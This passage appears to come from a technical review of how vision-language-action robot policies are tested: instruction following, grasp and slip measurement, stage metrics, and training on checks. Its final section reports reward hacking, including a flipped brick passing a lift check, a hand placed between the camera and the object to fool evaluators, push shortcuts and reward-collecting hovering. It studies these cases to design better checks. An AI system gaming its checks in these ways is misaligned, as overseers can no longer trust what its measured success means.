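OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed an instruction in the Object group, where the arrangement of the groceries reveals the task. In the Goal group, all ten tasks share one kitchen scene, and every policy's success rate fell sharply without an instruction. These results fit the changed-request test, in which OpenVLA-OFT followed the scene and π0.5 followed the name. But a large drop shows only that a policy uses the instruction. π0.5's success rate fell by 70 percentage points in the Object group, yet the policy still usually goes to the old place when someone moves the object.

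A low success rate without an instruction can also mislead, because the success checker tests for only one task. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, checked for all ten tasks in the Goal group at every step. They ran six policies from the same 200 starting scenes and changed only the instruction. They also recorded the first object the robot touched, and counted the robot as still only if it touched nothing, completed no task and moved its hand less than five centimetres.

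Every policy moved in every episode when the instruction was empty. Five of the six policies completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. Their usual success rate was only 2.5% to 9.0%, because the task they completed was rarely the one being checked. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5% of episodes, and according to the log, the stove was the first object it touched in 198 of 200.

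The instruction determined which task the robot carried out. When Jang and colleagues gave two versions of GR00T N1.7 the instruction for another task in the same scene, the models completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. With an empty instruction, the models completed it in 3% and 5%. This is good evidence that the models distinguish the ten instructions, but weak evidence that they find objects by sight, because each object is in nearly the same place in all ten tasks.

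The same two policies also never stayed still when given impossible requests such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red", and they completed some task in 61% and 73% of episodes. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to an empty instruction didn't stop any of the six policies. A more successful safeguard compared the policy's first planned movements with those it would make for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if they were nearly the same. This worked for five policies when the instruction was empty or meaningless. For π0.5, it also blocked 22% of valid instructions.

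### Scenes in which the instruction is necessary

In every *InstructMove* scene, several objects are within reach, and only the instruction identifies the right one. The policies train on demonstrations with varied layouts, and the tests use new layouts. In the category task, Zhao and colleagues put the target among five objects of other kinds. In the attribute task, they put it with two objects of the same kind that differ in colour, size, shape or material. In the spatial task, the robot must use a phrase such as "left of the bowl" to choose between two objects of the same kind.

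The table gives reach and lift rates over 100 episodes. The second column shows how often the hand would reach the right object if it went to one of the candidates at random.

| Task | Random choice | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Motus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 17% | 34%, 4% | 82%, 57% | 76%, 17% | 41%, 10% |
| Attribute | 33% | 44%, 5% | 81%, 62% | 76%, 7% | 69%, 17% |
| Spatial | 50% | 36%, 2% | 46%, 15% | 50%, 1% | 51%, 2% |

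In the category and attribute tasks, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reach the right object far more often than chance, but GR00T N1.7 then rarely lifts it. In the spatial task, no policy does better than choosing at random between the two candidates, which would give a reach rate of 50%. That rate is no evidence that a policy understood "left of", although it would be well above chance with six objects.

Zhao and colleagues also kept 100 scenes fixed and changed the instruction. π0.5 reached the original target in 74% of the scenes and a newly requested object in 72%, so it could redirect its hand to another object, which it mostly failed to do in the LIBERO scenes. But when the instruction was empty or named an object that wasn't there, it still lifted something in about two thirds of episodes.

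In the 18 category episodes in which π0.5 didn't reach its target, it usually lifted a distractor instead, and 15 of the distractors it lifted resembled the target in some way. When asked for a yellow lemon, for example, it went for a yellow lotion bottle. Recording only "wrong object" would hide this pattern, so the tester should record which object it was.

### Why the training scenes matter

π0.5 reached 82% of its category targets after 100 demonstrations for each task. In Emukpere and colleagues' fully random scenes, it reached 16% after 100,000. The two studies use different scenes and measures, and *InstructMove* counts a reach at any time in the episode rather than only at the end. They also trained π0.5 differently. Emukpere and colleagues adjusted only the part that generates movements, while Zhao and colleagues also made small adjustments to the part that processes images and language.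 This may explain some of the gap. The low score in the random scenes is therefore weak evidence that π0.5 can't learn to find objects across a whole table.

Varied scenes also helped on real robots. Zhao and colleagues compared π0.5 trained on 200 real demonstrations with a version also trained on 2,000 simulated ones, which showed a wider range of objects of the same kinds. In 50 real trials, reaches rose from 19 to 34 and lifts from 11 to 18. In both cases the robot lifted a little over half of the objects it reached, so the extra data seems to have helped mainly with finding the right object.

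Chen and colleagues trained policies for a real UR5e arm, using 400 demonstrations for each. One policy learned from a single layout and another from four layouts, in which the same instruction required reaching to different places. When the object was in a position absent from the training data, the first policy succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 30. A third policy, trained on matched pairs of layouts in the same update, succeeded in 35. In familiar positions, all three succeeded in 37 to 40 of 40 trials.

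The new scenes helped only with what they varied. In LIBERO's Spatial group, the researchers added scenes with different destinations, but every instruction still asked for the bowl. When they tested π0.5 with new destinations, it wrongly put the bowl in the original place in 3 of 30 episodes, down from 29 of 30 before they added the scenes. It still picked up the bowl when the instruction named a different object.

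## Whether the robot secured and raised the object

After the hand reaches the right mug, the fingers can still close on nothing, touch the mug without gripping it, let it slip on the way up, or crack it. The robot can also drop the mug after the success checker has passed the episode. Most of these failures leave the mug on the tabletop, so an image of the final scene rarely shows which one occurred. For failures that are easy to confuse, the table gives a measurement that tells them apart.

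| Failures | Measurement | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Missed closure, contact without grip | Force between the fingers and the mug | The force stays at zero in a missed closure |
| Contact without grip, slip during the lift | Load on the wrist | Before a slip, the robot carries the mug's weight for a moment |
| Slip, early release | Finger opening | The fingers open before a release, but stay closed or close further in a slip |
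| Slip, damage | Condition of the object | A robot can keep a firm hold of a mug that it has cracked |
| Slip during the lift, drop after success | Time of the loss | The drop comes after the checker's verdict, so the recording has to continue |

Some of these errors also occur in successful episodes. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of 120 pick-and-place tasks, automatically logs dropped objects, wrong-object grasps and gripper collisions. In one episode counted as a success, the robot dropped a milk jug too early, so the jug missed the bin, and also put an orange in the bin by mistake. A log entry for a dropped object doesn't show whether the fingers opened too soon, which calls for better timing, or the object slid out, which calls for a better grip. The tester should therefore record the finger opening as well.

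### Contact that can carry the weight

Contact without grip can be hard to detect, because two fingers may press on a mug from opposite sides and still be unable to lift it. We can call contact *effective* if it transmits the force that the task needs. When two flat fingers raise a mug straight up, that force comes from friction, and the mug stays in the hand if:

2 × μ × F ≥ W × (1 + a ÷ g)

Here *F* is the squeezing force of each finger, *W* is the mug's weight, *a* is the hand's upward acceleration and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. The coefficient of friction, *μ*, is the sideways force the surfaces can resist per newton of squeezing force.

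Suppose a mug weighs three newtons and each of two fingers squeezes it with five. If the mug is dry and the coefficient of friction, *μ*, is 0.5, the fingers can carry up to five newtons. If it is wet and *μ* is 0.25, they can carry only 2.5 newtons, and the mug stays behind when the hand rises. If *μ* is 0.32, they can carry 3.2 newtons. That is enough to hold the mug still, but accelerating it upwards at two metres per second squared takes about 3.6 newtons.

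Before the lift, the table supports the mug, so the simulator's grasp formula passes in all three cases. The tester can reveal the difference by checking the grasp again after a trial lift of one centimetre.

Other tasks need force in a different direction. To plug in a charger, the robot has to push it straight toward the socket, and a grip that lifts the charger easily may let it slide back through the fingers.

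### How many approaches lead to a grasp

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, measured how often policies get close to an object and then fail to grasp it. Their test suite, INT-ACT, has 50 simulated tasks such as "put the carrot on the plate". The tasks vary the objects, the wording of the instruction and the distractors. Each task has 24 arrangements of the scene, and the researchers ran each arrangement with three random seeds, which makes 72 episodes per task and policy. They used three measures:

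- **Intention:** the gripper comes within five centimetres of the correct object at any frame.
- **Grasp:** the gripper grasps the correct object at any point.
- **Success:** the robot completes the task.

| Policy | Intention | Grasp | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| π0, without its earlier robot training | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
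| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

The first policy is the released π0 model, trained further on BridgeV2, a large robot dataset. The second starts from the same vision-language model as π0 but learned robot movements only from BridgeV2. Octo is an older kind of policy that doesn't build on a full vision-language model.

The fine-tuned π0's rate falls about 30 percentage points from approach to grasp and another 24 from grasp to success. If every approach led to a grasp and the same share of grasps still led to success, the success rate would rise from 30% to about 47%. If instead every grasp led to success, it would rise to 54%. Better grasping alone would therefore leave many failures, as it did with the cracker box, where collisions remained.

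### Does coming close show intention?

Fang and colleagues call the difference between the first and last columns the *intention-action gap*. They conclude that the policies built on vision-language models generally identify what to do but can't carry it out. The grasp and success rates show that execution is poor, but the intention rate is weaker evidence that the policies identify what to do.

A single frame is enough to meet the measure, so an arm qualifies even if it only passes the carrot on its way to the plate or knocks the carrot away. A brief pass would not count under the stricter approach rule in *ManipScope*.

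The scenes matter even more than the radius. The simplest ones contain only the object to pick up and its destination, so a policy could reach a rate of 100% without linking the word "carrot" to the right object.

The rate falls when the scene contains a competing object. In one set of tasks, the instruction described the object indirectly, for example as a rabbit's favourite vegetable, and the scene contained a misleading object such as a toy bunny. The fine-tuned π0 came near the correct object in only 38.9% of these episodes, compared with 89.5% with an indirect description and no distractors, and 82.9% with distractors and an ordinary instruction. In a task with orange juice and a negation in the instruction, the gripper came near the juice in 3% of episodes and the robot moved some other object in 78%. The measure can therefore detect when the robot approaches the wrong object, but only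 in scenes that contain another object it might approach.

A better sign of an attempted grasp is that the fingers start to close within the five-centimetre radius. This would count a hand that closes just beside the carrot, but not an arm that only passes by. The tester could then separate the episodes in which the robot tried to grasp the carrot and missed from those in which it never tried.

### The same object with a different destination

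Fang and colleagues also changed only the destination. A robot has to grip a drink can before placing it, so one might expect the grasp rate to stay the same. The table gives episode counts out of 72, calculated from the published rates. A ramekin is a small baking dish.

| Destination of the can | Fine-tuned π0 came near it | Fine-tuned π0 grasped it | Other π0 version grasped it |
|---|---|---|---|
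| Plate | 72 | 65 | 63 |
| Keyboard | 72 | 56 | 60 |
| Wheel | 65 | 53 | 52 |
| Ramekin | 56 | 41 | 61 |

The fine-tuned π0 made 24 fewer grasps when a ramekin replaced the plate. The ramekin probably didn't block the gripper, since the other version of π0 grasped the can almost as often with the ramekin as with the plate. More than half of the drop comes from the approach. The hand came near the can in 16 fewer episodes, and at the grasp rate seen with the plate, those episodes would have produced about 14 grasps.

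The fine-tuned π0 came near the carrot in every episode with all four destinations, which seems to make grasping easier to separate from approach. It grasped the carrot 44 times with the plate and 35 times with the ramekin, but a difference of nine in 72 could easily be due to chance.

When the instruction described the carrot by its appearance instead of naming it, the fine-tuned π0 still came near the carrot in 71 of 72 episodes but grasped it in only 26, down from 44 when the instruction named it. The carrot and plate were the same in both conditions.

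Fang and colleagues take such results as a sign that the link between understanding and movement is brittle. This makes sense because every movement a VLA makes depends on the whole image and the whole instruction. An unfamiliar word or object could shift the hand by a centimetre or two, which is too little to fail a five-centimetre approach check but enough to miss a carrot. It could be useful for the destination to influence the grasp, since people also grip a can differently depending on where they want to put it, but that wouldn't explain why the robot grasps the can less often.

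The researchers also write that all the VLAs kept approaching the correct object whatever the destination, but their detailed results for SpatialVLA contradict this. The model came near the can in every episode with the plate as the destination, but in only 17% of those with the keyboard. It grasped the can every time it came near, so its problem with the keyboard was the approach.

The counts of 72 also overstate the evidence. SpatialVLA's rates for the can and the carrot are all multiples of 1/24, as would happen if the three runs of each arrangement always ended the same way. The repeats may have added no information for that policy.

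### Too loose or too tight

Grasps on delicate objects are harder to score because the robot can fail by squeezing too much as well as too little. *Learning Force-Regulated Robotic Manipulation with a Low-Cost Tactile-Force-Controlled Gripper* defines a stable grasp separately for each of its six real tasks. A stable grasp is a stricter criterion than the contact score in the VeriTouch trials, which a robot keeps even if it drops the object afterwards.

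A potato chip must not slip or crack, and the suitable force for it is only 0.9 to 1.8 newtons. A chip counts as broken if visible fragments come off, but not if it sheds a little powder. For tofu and cherry tomatoes, the researchers also limit the deformation:

deformation = (finger opening at first contact − finger opening in the final grip) ÷ finger opening at first contact

The deformation limit for a cherry tomato is 23%. If the fingers first touch a tomato at an opening of 30 millimetres and close to 24, the deformation is 20% and the grasp passes. If they close to 22 millimetres, the deformation is 27% and the grasp fails, even if the tomato never slips.

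The researchers compared two ways of controlling the gripper. In position control, the policy sets the distance between the fingers, and in force control it sets how hard they squeeze. A tomato that has softened for two days looks the same as a fresh one, but the fingers have to close further to hold it. The force needed changes much less, so force control should be easier to learn.

The researchers tested three methods with each kind of control, running 30 trials per task. Diffusion Policy is a widely used method for learning from demonstrations. ViTac-MAE adds a network already trained to process touch readings. Their own method, RETAF, uses Diffusion Policy to control the arm and a second, faster network to adjust the gripper's squeeze based on touch and the wrist camera.

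| Method | Stable grasps, position control | Stable grasps, force control |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy with touch | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| ViTac-MAE | 27.2% | 32.8% |
| RETAF | 36.1% | 59.4% |

The reach rates were similar or slightly lower with force control, so the gain came after the hand had arrived.

Fast force adjustment also mattered. In a separate comparison on three of the tasks, RETAF, which normally adjusts its force more than 80 times per second, achieved a stable grasp in 60.0% of trials. The rate fell to 36.7% without touch, and to 26.7% with touch but only five adjustments per second.

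The stable-grasp score still combines two opposite faults. With position control, Diffusion Policy tended to leave the fingers too far apart, and the object slipped. With force control, it tended to squeeze too hard and break the object. An engineer who saw only this score wouldn't know whether to increase or reduce the force. It would be more useful to record separately whether the robot kept hold of the object and whether the object was undamaged.

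### When the grasp is not the problem

On two tasks with rigid objects, inserting a peg and inserting a block, RETAF and Diffusion Policy with force control succeeded about equally often. A rigid peg tolerates a wide range of forces, and the hard part is lining it up with the hole. A finer measure of grip force would probably have added little to this comparison.

They then varied the number of demonstrations for RETAF. The counts below come from the published percentages, with 30 trials each.

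| Task | Demonstrations | Stable grasps | Successes | Failures after a grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a cherry tomato | 50 | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| Pick a cherry tomato | 100 | 27 | 24 | 3 |
| Insert a peg | 50 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Insert a peg | 100 | 29 | 14 | 15 |

The stage counts confirm that most peg failures came after the grasp. The researchers add that the extra demonstrations mainly improved the positioning of the peg, because success kept rising while the grasp rate changed little. But grasps and successes both rose by four, and failures after a grasp stayed at 15, so the gain could have come entirely from the four additional grasps. The experiment had only 30 trials per row, too few to tell which explanation is right.

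### Trying again after a miss

A missed grasp does less harm if the robot notices it. In *Visible Touch*, Dogan, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied whether touch information helps a robot do so. They fitted the fingers of a real robot with magnetic touch sensors and drew the readings on the camera images as small arrows at the sensors' positions. π0.5 could then use the readings without any change to its structure.

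They trained it on about 100 demonstrations per task and ran 30 trials of each version on each task. The table shows four of the eight versions and three of the four tasks. In the second version, markers show where the sensors are but not whether anything touches them. The last version draws one arrow on the camera images for each of the nine sensing points per finger, and the third shows the arrows in a separate image.

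| Version | Tube: pick, insert | Mug: pick, place | Charger: pick, insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | 5, 0 | 11, 11 | 9, 0 |
| Position markers | 21, 7 | 14, 11 | 9, 0 |
| Touch in a separate image | 9, 0 | 18, 16 | 17, 0 |
| Touch on the camera images | 24, 16 | 22, 21 | 18, 2 |

The criterion for a pick differs slightly between tasks. The robot has to get the tube clear of its holder, lift the mug and hold it stably, and hold the charger securely. The pick rates are therefore weak evidence of which object is hardest to grip.

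Dogan and colleagues report that when the policy failed to grasp the transparent test tube, it tried again only if it had touch information. Without touch, the remaining time ran out. They suggest that the policy couldn't detect the miss from the images. In the other three tasks, it tried again with or without touch, presumably because a missed mug is easy to see.

This explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't show that touch is necessary for the pick. The version with position markers had no touch information and still picked up the tube 21 times, only three fewer than the best version. Much of the improvement may have come from seeing exactly where the fingertips were. Touch also wasn't sufficient, because the version with a separate touch image picked up the tube only nine times. Touch seems to have helped more with inserting the tube, which the best version did 16 times and the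 version with position markers did seven times.

The researchers describe the retries but don't count them. To measure the effect, a tester could report, for each version, how many first attempts missed, how many of those led to a second attempt, and how many second attempts worked. The robot has retried if its fingers close fully, open, and then close again.

The differences between versions also depend on chance in training, because the researchers trained only one model for each combination of task and version. The robot picked up the tube six times when the arrows on the images showed whether each of the nine points was in contact, but not the direction or strength of the contact. It picked up the tube far more often when the images had position markers but no contact information, which suggests that chance in training matters.

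A simulated comparison on LIBERO supports a link between touch and grasping. For a small policy without a pretrained model, drawing contact on the images did not improve success in tasks that needed no grasp, but raised it by an average of 43.3 percentage points in the seven tasks that needed several grasps. The gains were also largest where the policy had the most room to improve, so the number of grasps may not fully explain them.

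### Do the extra measures add anything?

In *RoboEval*, Wang, Ung and colleagues (2025) looked at whether measures of behaviour are related to success. They ran four policies on eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with three to five variations of each task. Their measures include the length and smoothness of the motion, collisions, differences in height and speed between the two hands, and slips. They count a slip when a grasped object unintentionally loses contact with the gripper.

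The correlation between the measure and success was statistically significant for 59.4% of task-measure pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rest may have fallen short because some tasks had few successful episodes and some allow several good ways of moving.

A measure can correlate with success without adding information. If slips occurred in every failed episode and no successful one, the correlation would be perfect, but the slip count would add nothing to the success result. A measure that does not correlate with success could be useless, or it could describe something the success checker ignores, such as how roughly the robot treats the object. The more useful test is whether the measure distinguishes policies that succeed equally often.

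In the researchers' example, the robot had to lift a tray that started at different angles. The four policies succeeded in 63% to 76% of episodes, and none of the differences were statistically significant. But ACT, a policy that learns from demonstrations, had fewer slips than the others, and ACT and Diffusion Policy moved more smoothly than the other two. Someone who wants the robot to carry glasses on the tray would have reason to choose ACT.

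The lack of a significant difference in success rates doesn't mean that the rates were equal. ACT had the highest success rate, at 76%, and Diffusion Policy the lowest. With more episodes, ACT might have turned out to be better on success as well.

The tester should also divide the number of slips by the number of grasps, because a robot that never grips the tray gets a perfect count of zero slips.

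Stage results can help most when nearly every episode fails. In the hardest version of a book-shelving task, the robot has to push the flat book over the edge of the table before it can grip and lift it. No policy succeeded in more than 4% of episodes, and the stage results showed that most failures occurred during the push or the lift. In a related task, most policies failed at the push, but ACT usually pushed the book and then failed to lift it, so it needs different training examples from the others.

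At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues compared the smoothness and efficiency of motion of three policies that almost always succeeded at turning a valve. But they name ACT as the best policy in the main text and Diffusion Policy in the figure caption, so readers can't use the comparison to choose between the two without going back to the data.

Scoring an additional stage sometimes adds little information. In the mug task in *Visible Touch*, the policy using only camera images picked up the mug 11 times and placed it 11 times, and the version with touch on the images placed it after 21 of 22 picks. The placing count is almost redundant for these two versions, so the tester could use the time for more trials of the pick.

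A combined progress score can even be higher on tasks that a policy completes less often. In *RoboLab*, π0.5 completed 29.7% of its episodes on simple tasks and 13.5% on complex ones. Its average progress score, where 1 means a completed task, was 0.39 on the simple tasks and 0.44 on the complex ones. The score can be higher on complex tasks because they have more steps that can earn partial credit.

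## What happens when a policy is trained on the checks

Most VLAs first learn by imitating demonstrations, and the checks only score the trained policy. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy tries the task many times, and a training program makes movements that earned a high score, or *reward*, more likely. The reward often comes from the same kind of check that testers use. *PolicyTrim* (2026) describes a pass-or-fail reward for success as universal among VLA methods that use a popular algorithm called GRPO. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other methods that reward partial progress.

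A check can be accurate enough for measurement and still fail as a reward. Suppose a lift check gives a false pass in one episode out of 100, when the robot happens to tip the mug oddly. The measured success rate is then off by one percentage point. But in training, the odd tip gets the same reward as a real lift, so it becomes more likely. If tipping is easier to learn than lifting, it could become the robot's usual behaviour, and most passes would then be false even with the same check.

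GRPO can strengthen a rare false pass considerably. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, used it to train OpenVLA-OFT. The policy makes several attempts from the same starting scene, and each attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. The program then calculates:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes movements from attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 1 if four of eight attempts pass, and about 2.6 if only one passes. The program skips groups in which every attempt has the same result, so a hard scene with eight failures has no effect on the policy. But if the checker wrongly passes one of the eight, training strongly reinforces that attempt's movements.

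### The overturned brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm didn't learn the task when they rewarded only stacking, because random movements hardly ever stack two bricks, so they also rewarded earlier stages. In their final design, the arm earned 0.125 for having its fingertips around the brick, 0.25 for having the brick at least three centimetres above the table, and 1 for stacking it.

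The researchers reasoned that the brick could be three centimetres up only if the arm was holding it. But at one stage of the design, the code calculated the grasp reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. The paper doesn't specify the point. If it was on the underside, for example, turning the brick upside down would raise that point by the height of the brick.

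This check might have worked well as a measurement, because a policy that imitates lifting will rarely flip a brick. A separate lift check based on the brick's lowest point would have caught the error, and so would a check that the table no longer supports the brick.

Popov and colleagues also found that the rewards for reaching and grasping could produce a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. Such a grip would pass a grasp check, but a low conversion rate from grasp to stack would reveal the problem.

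### The hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used human judgement instead of a hand-written reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A *reward model*, a network that predicts these choices, learned to give the preferred clips a higher total reward. If the totals for two clips are *r₁* and *r₂*, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is:

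e^r₁ ÷ (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, this is about 73%. The policy trained on the predicted rewards while people continued to compare new clips.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping. The training rewarded whatever looked like a grasp to the human evaluators. The developers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. A contact check would also have caught the false grasps.

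More comparisons from the same camera angle probably wouldn't have helped, because people would have kept making the same mistake. New comparisons do help when the policy starts doing things that nobody has judged yet. Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all the comparisons for the video game Pong at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

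Vision-language models that judge robot videos have a similar weakness: they often miss fingers closing on nothing. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 23% of a policy's failures. Training the policy on the judge's verdicts would make those failures more common and the others rarer, so the judge may then pass far more than 23% of the failures. A tester who corrects the success rate for the judge's errors would need to measure the judge's error rates again after training.

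### The pushed can

Li, Zuo and colleagues rewarded only the outcome. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and put it down, but after reinforcement learning it pushed the can to the pot. It also learned to push when the task was to place one object beside another. The researchers call this behaviour "pushcut", short for push-driven shortcut.

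The paper presents the push as a discovery and describes it as more efficient than the demonstrated method. It has a good case, because its stated objective is to bring the can next to the pot, and the push did that. The flipped brick, by contrast, was never in the air, and the hand in front of the camera never held anything. If the instruction asks only for the can to end up next to the pot, the push is a valid success and the grasp is a diagnostic stage. The push is a false pass if the instruction says "pick up the can". RoboTwin varies the wording of its instructions, so the right verdict could differ between episodes.

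The researchers gave the policy more freedom to make such discoveries by making its movements more random during training and removing a common penalty for diverging from the original policy. A successful push and a successful grasp earned the same reward, so the training presumably favoured whichever worked more often. *PolicyTrim* adds a reward for finishing in fewer steps, which would give a quick push an advantage even if both methods worked equally often.

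The push also makes the success rate harder to interpret. On the can task, the rate rose from 28.1% to 61.2% after reinforcement learning. The 2026 conference version of *SimpleVLA-RL* illustrates the push but doesn't report how many successes involved pushing, so the gain could come from better grasping, pushing, or both. Logging whether the robot gripped the can and whether the can left the table would show which.

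### When waiting pays more than finishing

Stage rewards can cause trouble even if every check is correct. Popov and colleagues saw an arm that held the brick but didn't stack it, because stacking it would have ended the grasp reward before the stacking reward began.

A small calculation with their reward values shows how this can happen. The arm earned its reward at every time step, and an episode lasted 150 steps. Suppose the arm is holding the brick in the air with 100 steps left:

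- If it keeps holding the brick, it earns 100 × 0.25 = 25.
- If it tries to stack the brick, suppose it earns nothing for ten steps while it lines up the bricks. If the attempt works, it then earns 90 × 1 = 90. If the attempt fails, it earns nothing more.

Trying to stack the brick gives a higher average reward than holding it only if the probability of success is above 25 ÷ 90, or about 28%. An arm that is still learning may succeed far less often than that, in which case it gets more reward by holding the brick than by practising the stack.

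The researchers' most successful reward increased from 0.25 to 0.5 per step as the arm brought the brick closer to the stacking position. With this addition, the arm learned the full task. But by the same calculation, hovering just short of the stack would earn almost 50, and the required probability of success would rise to about 56%. The calculation shows which behaviour earns more, but it doesn't predict which one the arm will learn.

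Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without stage rewards. They started the training episodes at different points along the path of an already trained policy, so that some began close to the finished stack. The arm then learned the task from the stacking reward alone.

Waiting can pay more even for a robot that never fails, if the episode ends as soon as it succeeds. Suppose a robot can lift a mug whenever it wants, and the lift earns 10 points and ends the episode. It also earns 0.25 points for contact. In a 150-step episode, it first touches the mug at step 51. The table compares the total reward for three behaviours:

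- **Wait:** it keeps touching the mug until time runs out.
- **Tap:** it touches the mug at every other step, 50 times in all, and ends without contact.
- **Lift:** it touches the mug for 20 steps and lifts it at the last of them.

| When contact earns 0.25 | Wait | Tap | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step with contact | 25 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Each time contact begins | 0.25 | 12.5 | 10.25 |
| Only the first time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10.25 |
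| When contact begins, with 0.25 deducted when it ends | 0.25 | 0 | 10.25 |

In the first row, the robot earns the most reward by waiting. Rewarding each new contact instead removes the incentive to wait, but the robot can then earn more by tapping the mug repeatedly than by lifting it. A one-time reward removes both incentives, but the training program has to record whether it has already given the reward.

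The last row is a simple *potential-based reward*. The developer gives every state a progress value, called its potential, and the robot earns the change in that value:

reward = potential after the step − potential before the step

Here the potential is 0.25 during contact and 0 otherwise. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate potentials cancel out, leaving the final potential minus the starting potential. The robot therefore can't collect more by staying in one place or going back and forth. Many training methods multiply rewards by a factor *γ*, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. The potential after the step must then also be multiplied by *γ*.

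Neither method corrects a faulty check. If the code measures the wrong point on a brick, the robot can still earn the grasp reward once by flipping the brick.

### Training on selected demonstrations

Checks can also influence training without serving as a reward. Shukla and colleagues used their event labels to choose which demonstrations a policy would imitate. In their groceries task, the simulated Fetch robot had two common ways of putting an object down. It released the object either within 15 centimetres of the goal, which they labelled "place", or from further away, which they labelled "drop". Both counted as successes. The simulator doesn't model breakage, but a real jar would be more likely to break when dropped.

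They made three sets of demonstrations, each with 500 per object, and trained a policy on each set. They then labelled the new policies' episodes in the same way.

| Demonstrations | Place : drop, training apartments | Place : drop, new apartments |
|---|---|---|
| Only "place" | 3.17 : 1 | 2.55 : 1 |
| Only "drop" | 1 : 2.22 | 1 : 2.86 |
| Half of each | 1 : 1.71 | 1 : 1.41 |

The policies tended towards the behaviour in their training demonstrations but didn't always reproduce it. After training only on "place" demonstrations, the policy still dropped the object in about a quarter of the successes labelled as either a place or a drop. When trained on equal numbers of place and drop demonstrations, the policy dropped the object more often than it placed it. Shukla and colleagues suggest that dropping is easier to imitate because the policy only has to get the gripper command right, while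 placing requires precise control of the whole arm. Some of the drops may also have come close to counting as places, since a release at 16 centimetres counts as a drop and one at 14 doesn't.

Using a faulty label to select demonstrations gives the policy less opportunity to exploit it than using it as a reward. A false pass can put a bad demonstration into the training set, but the policy doesn't then try thousands of variations that could produce more false passes. But these demonstrations came from policies trained with reinforcement learning, so the set could contain behaviour that exploited the earlier reward. Because the selection worked only partly, the tester still has to label what the new policy does.

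### Checks and scenes to keep out of training

On RoboTwin 2.0, Li, Zuo and colleagues used 1,000 scenes per task for reinforcement learning and tested the policies on 100 others. Testing on new scenes can reveal that a policy has memorised the training scenes, but not that it exploits the checker, because a checker that accepts a flipped brick in training will also accept one in a new scene.

The tester therefore also needs checks that were not used in training. For "pick up the mug", the reward could depend on the mug's height, while the tester reserves the force readings from each finger and the view from a second camera for testing. These checks should measure something different from the reward. If both rely on the gripper command, for example, the same error could make both wrong.

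It helps to run both kinds of check on the same episodes throughout training. Suppose the share of episodes passing the reward check rises from 30% to 80%, but the share passing the held-back check rises only from 28% to 35%. The policy has probably found a behaviour that passes only the reward check. Someone should watch the episodes that pass only that check, because the behaviour could be a flipped brick or an acceptable push.

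Trials on a real robot can serve as a held-back check for a policy trained in simulation. Li, Zuo and colleagues ran 50 real trials per task and found that success at pressing a bell rose from 30% to 60% after reinforcement learning in RoboTwin. Song and colleagues later found that RoboTwin's bell checker can accept a gripper that stops above the bell. Even if the training used this faulty checker, the policy got better at pressing a real bell.

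A held-back check becomes less useful each time it influences a decision. If a developer saves 50 versions of a policy and keeps the one that does best on the held-back check, they may pick a version that happens to exploit the check. If the developer adds the check to the reward, the tester needs a new held-back check. At least one check and one set of scenes should stay unused until the developer has chosen the final version.
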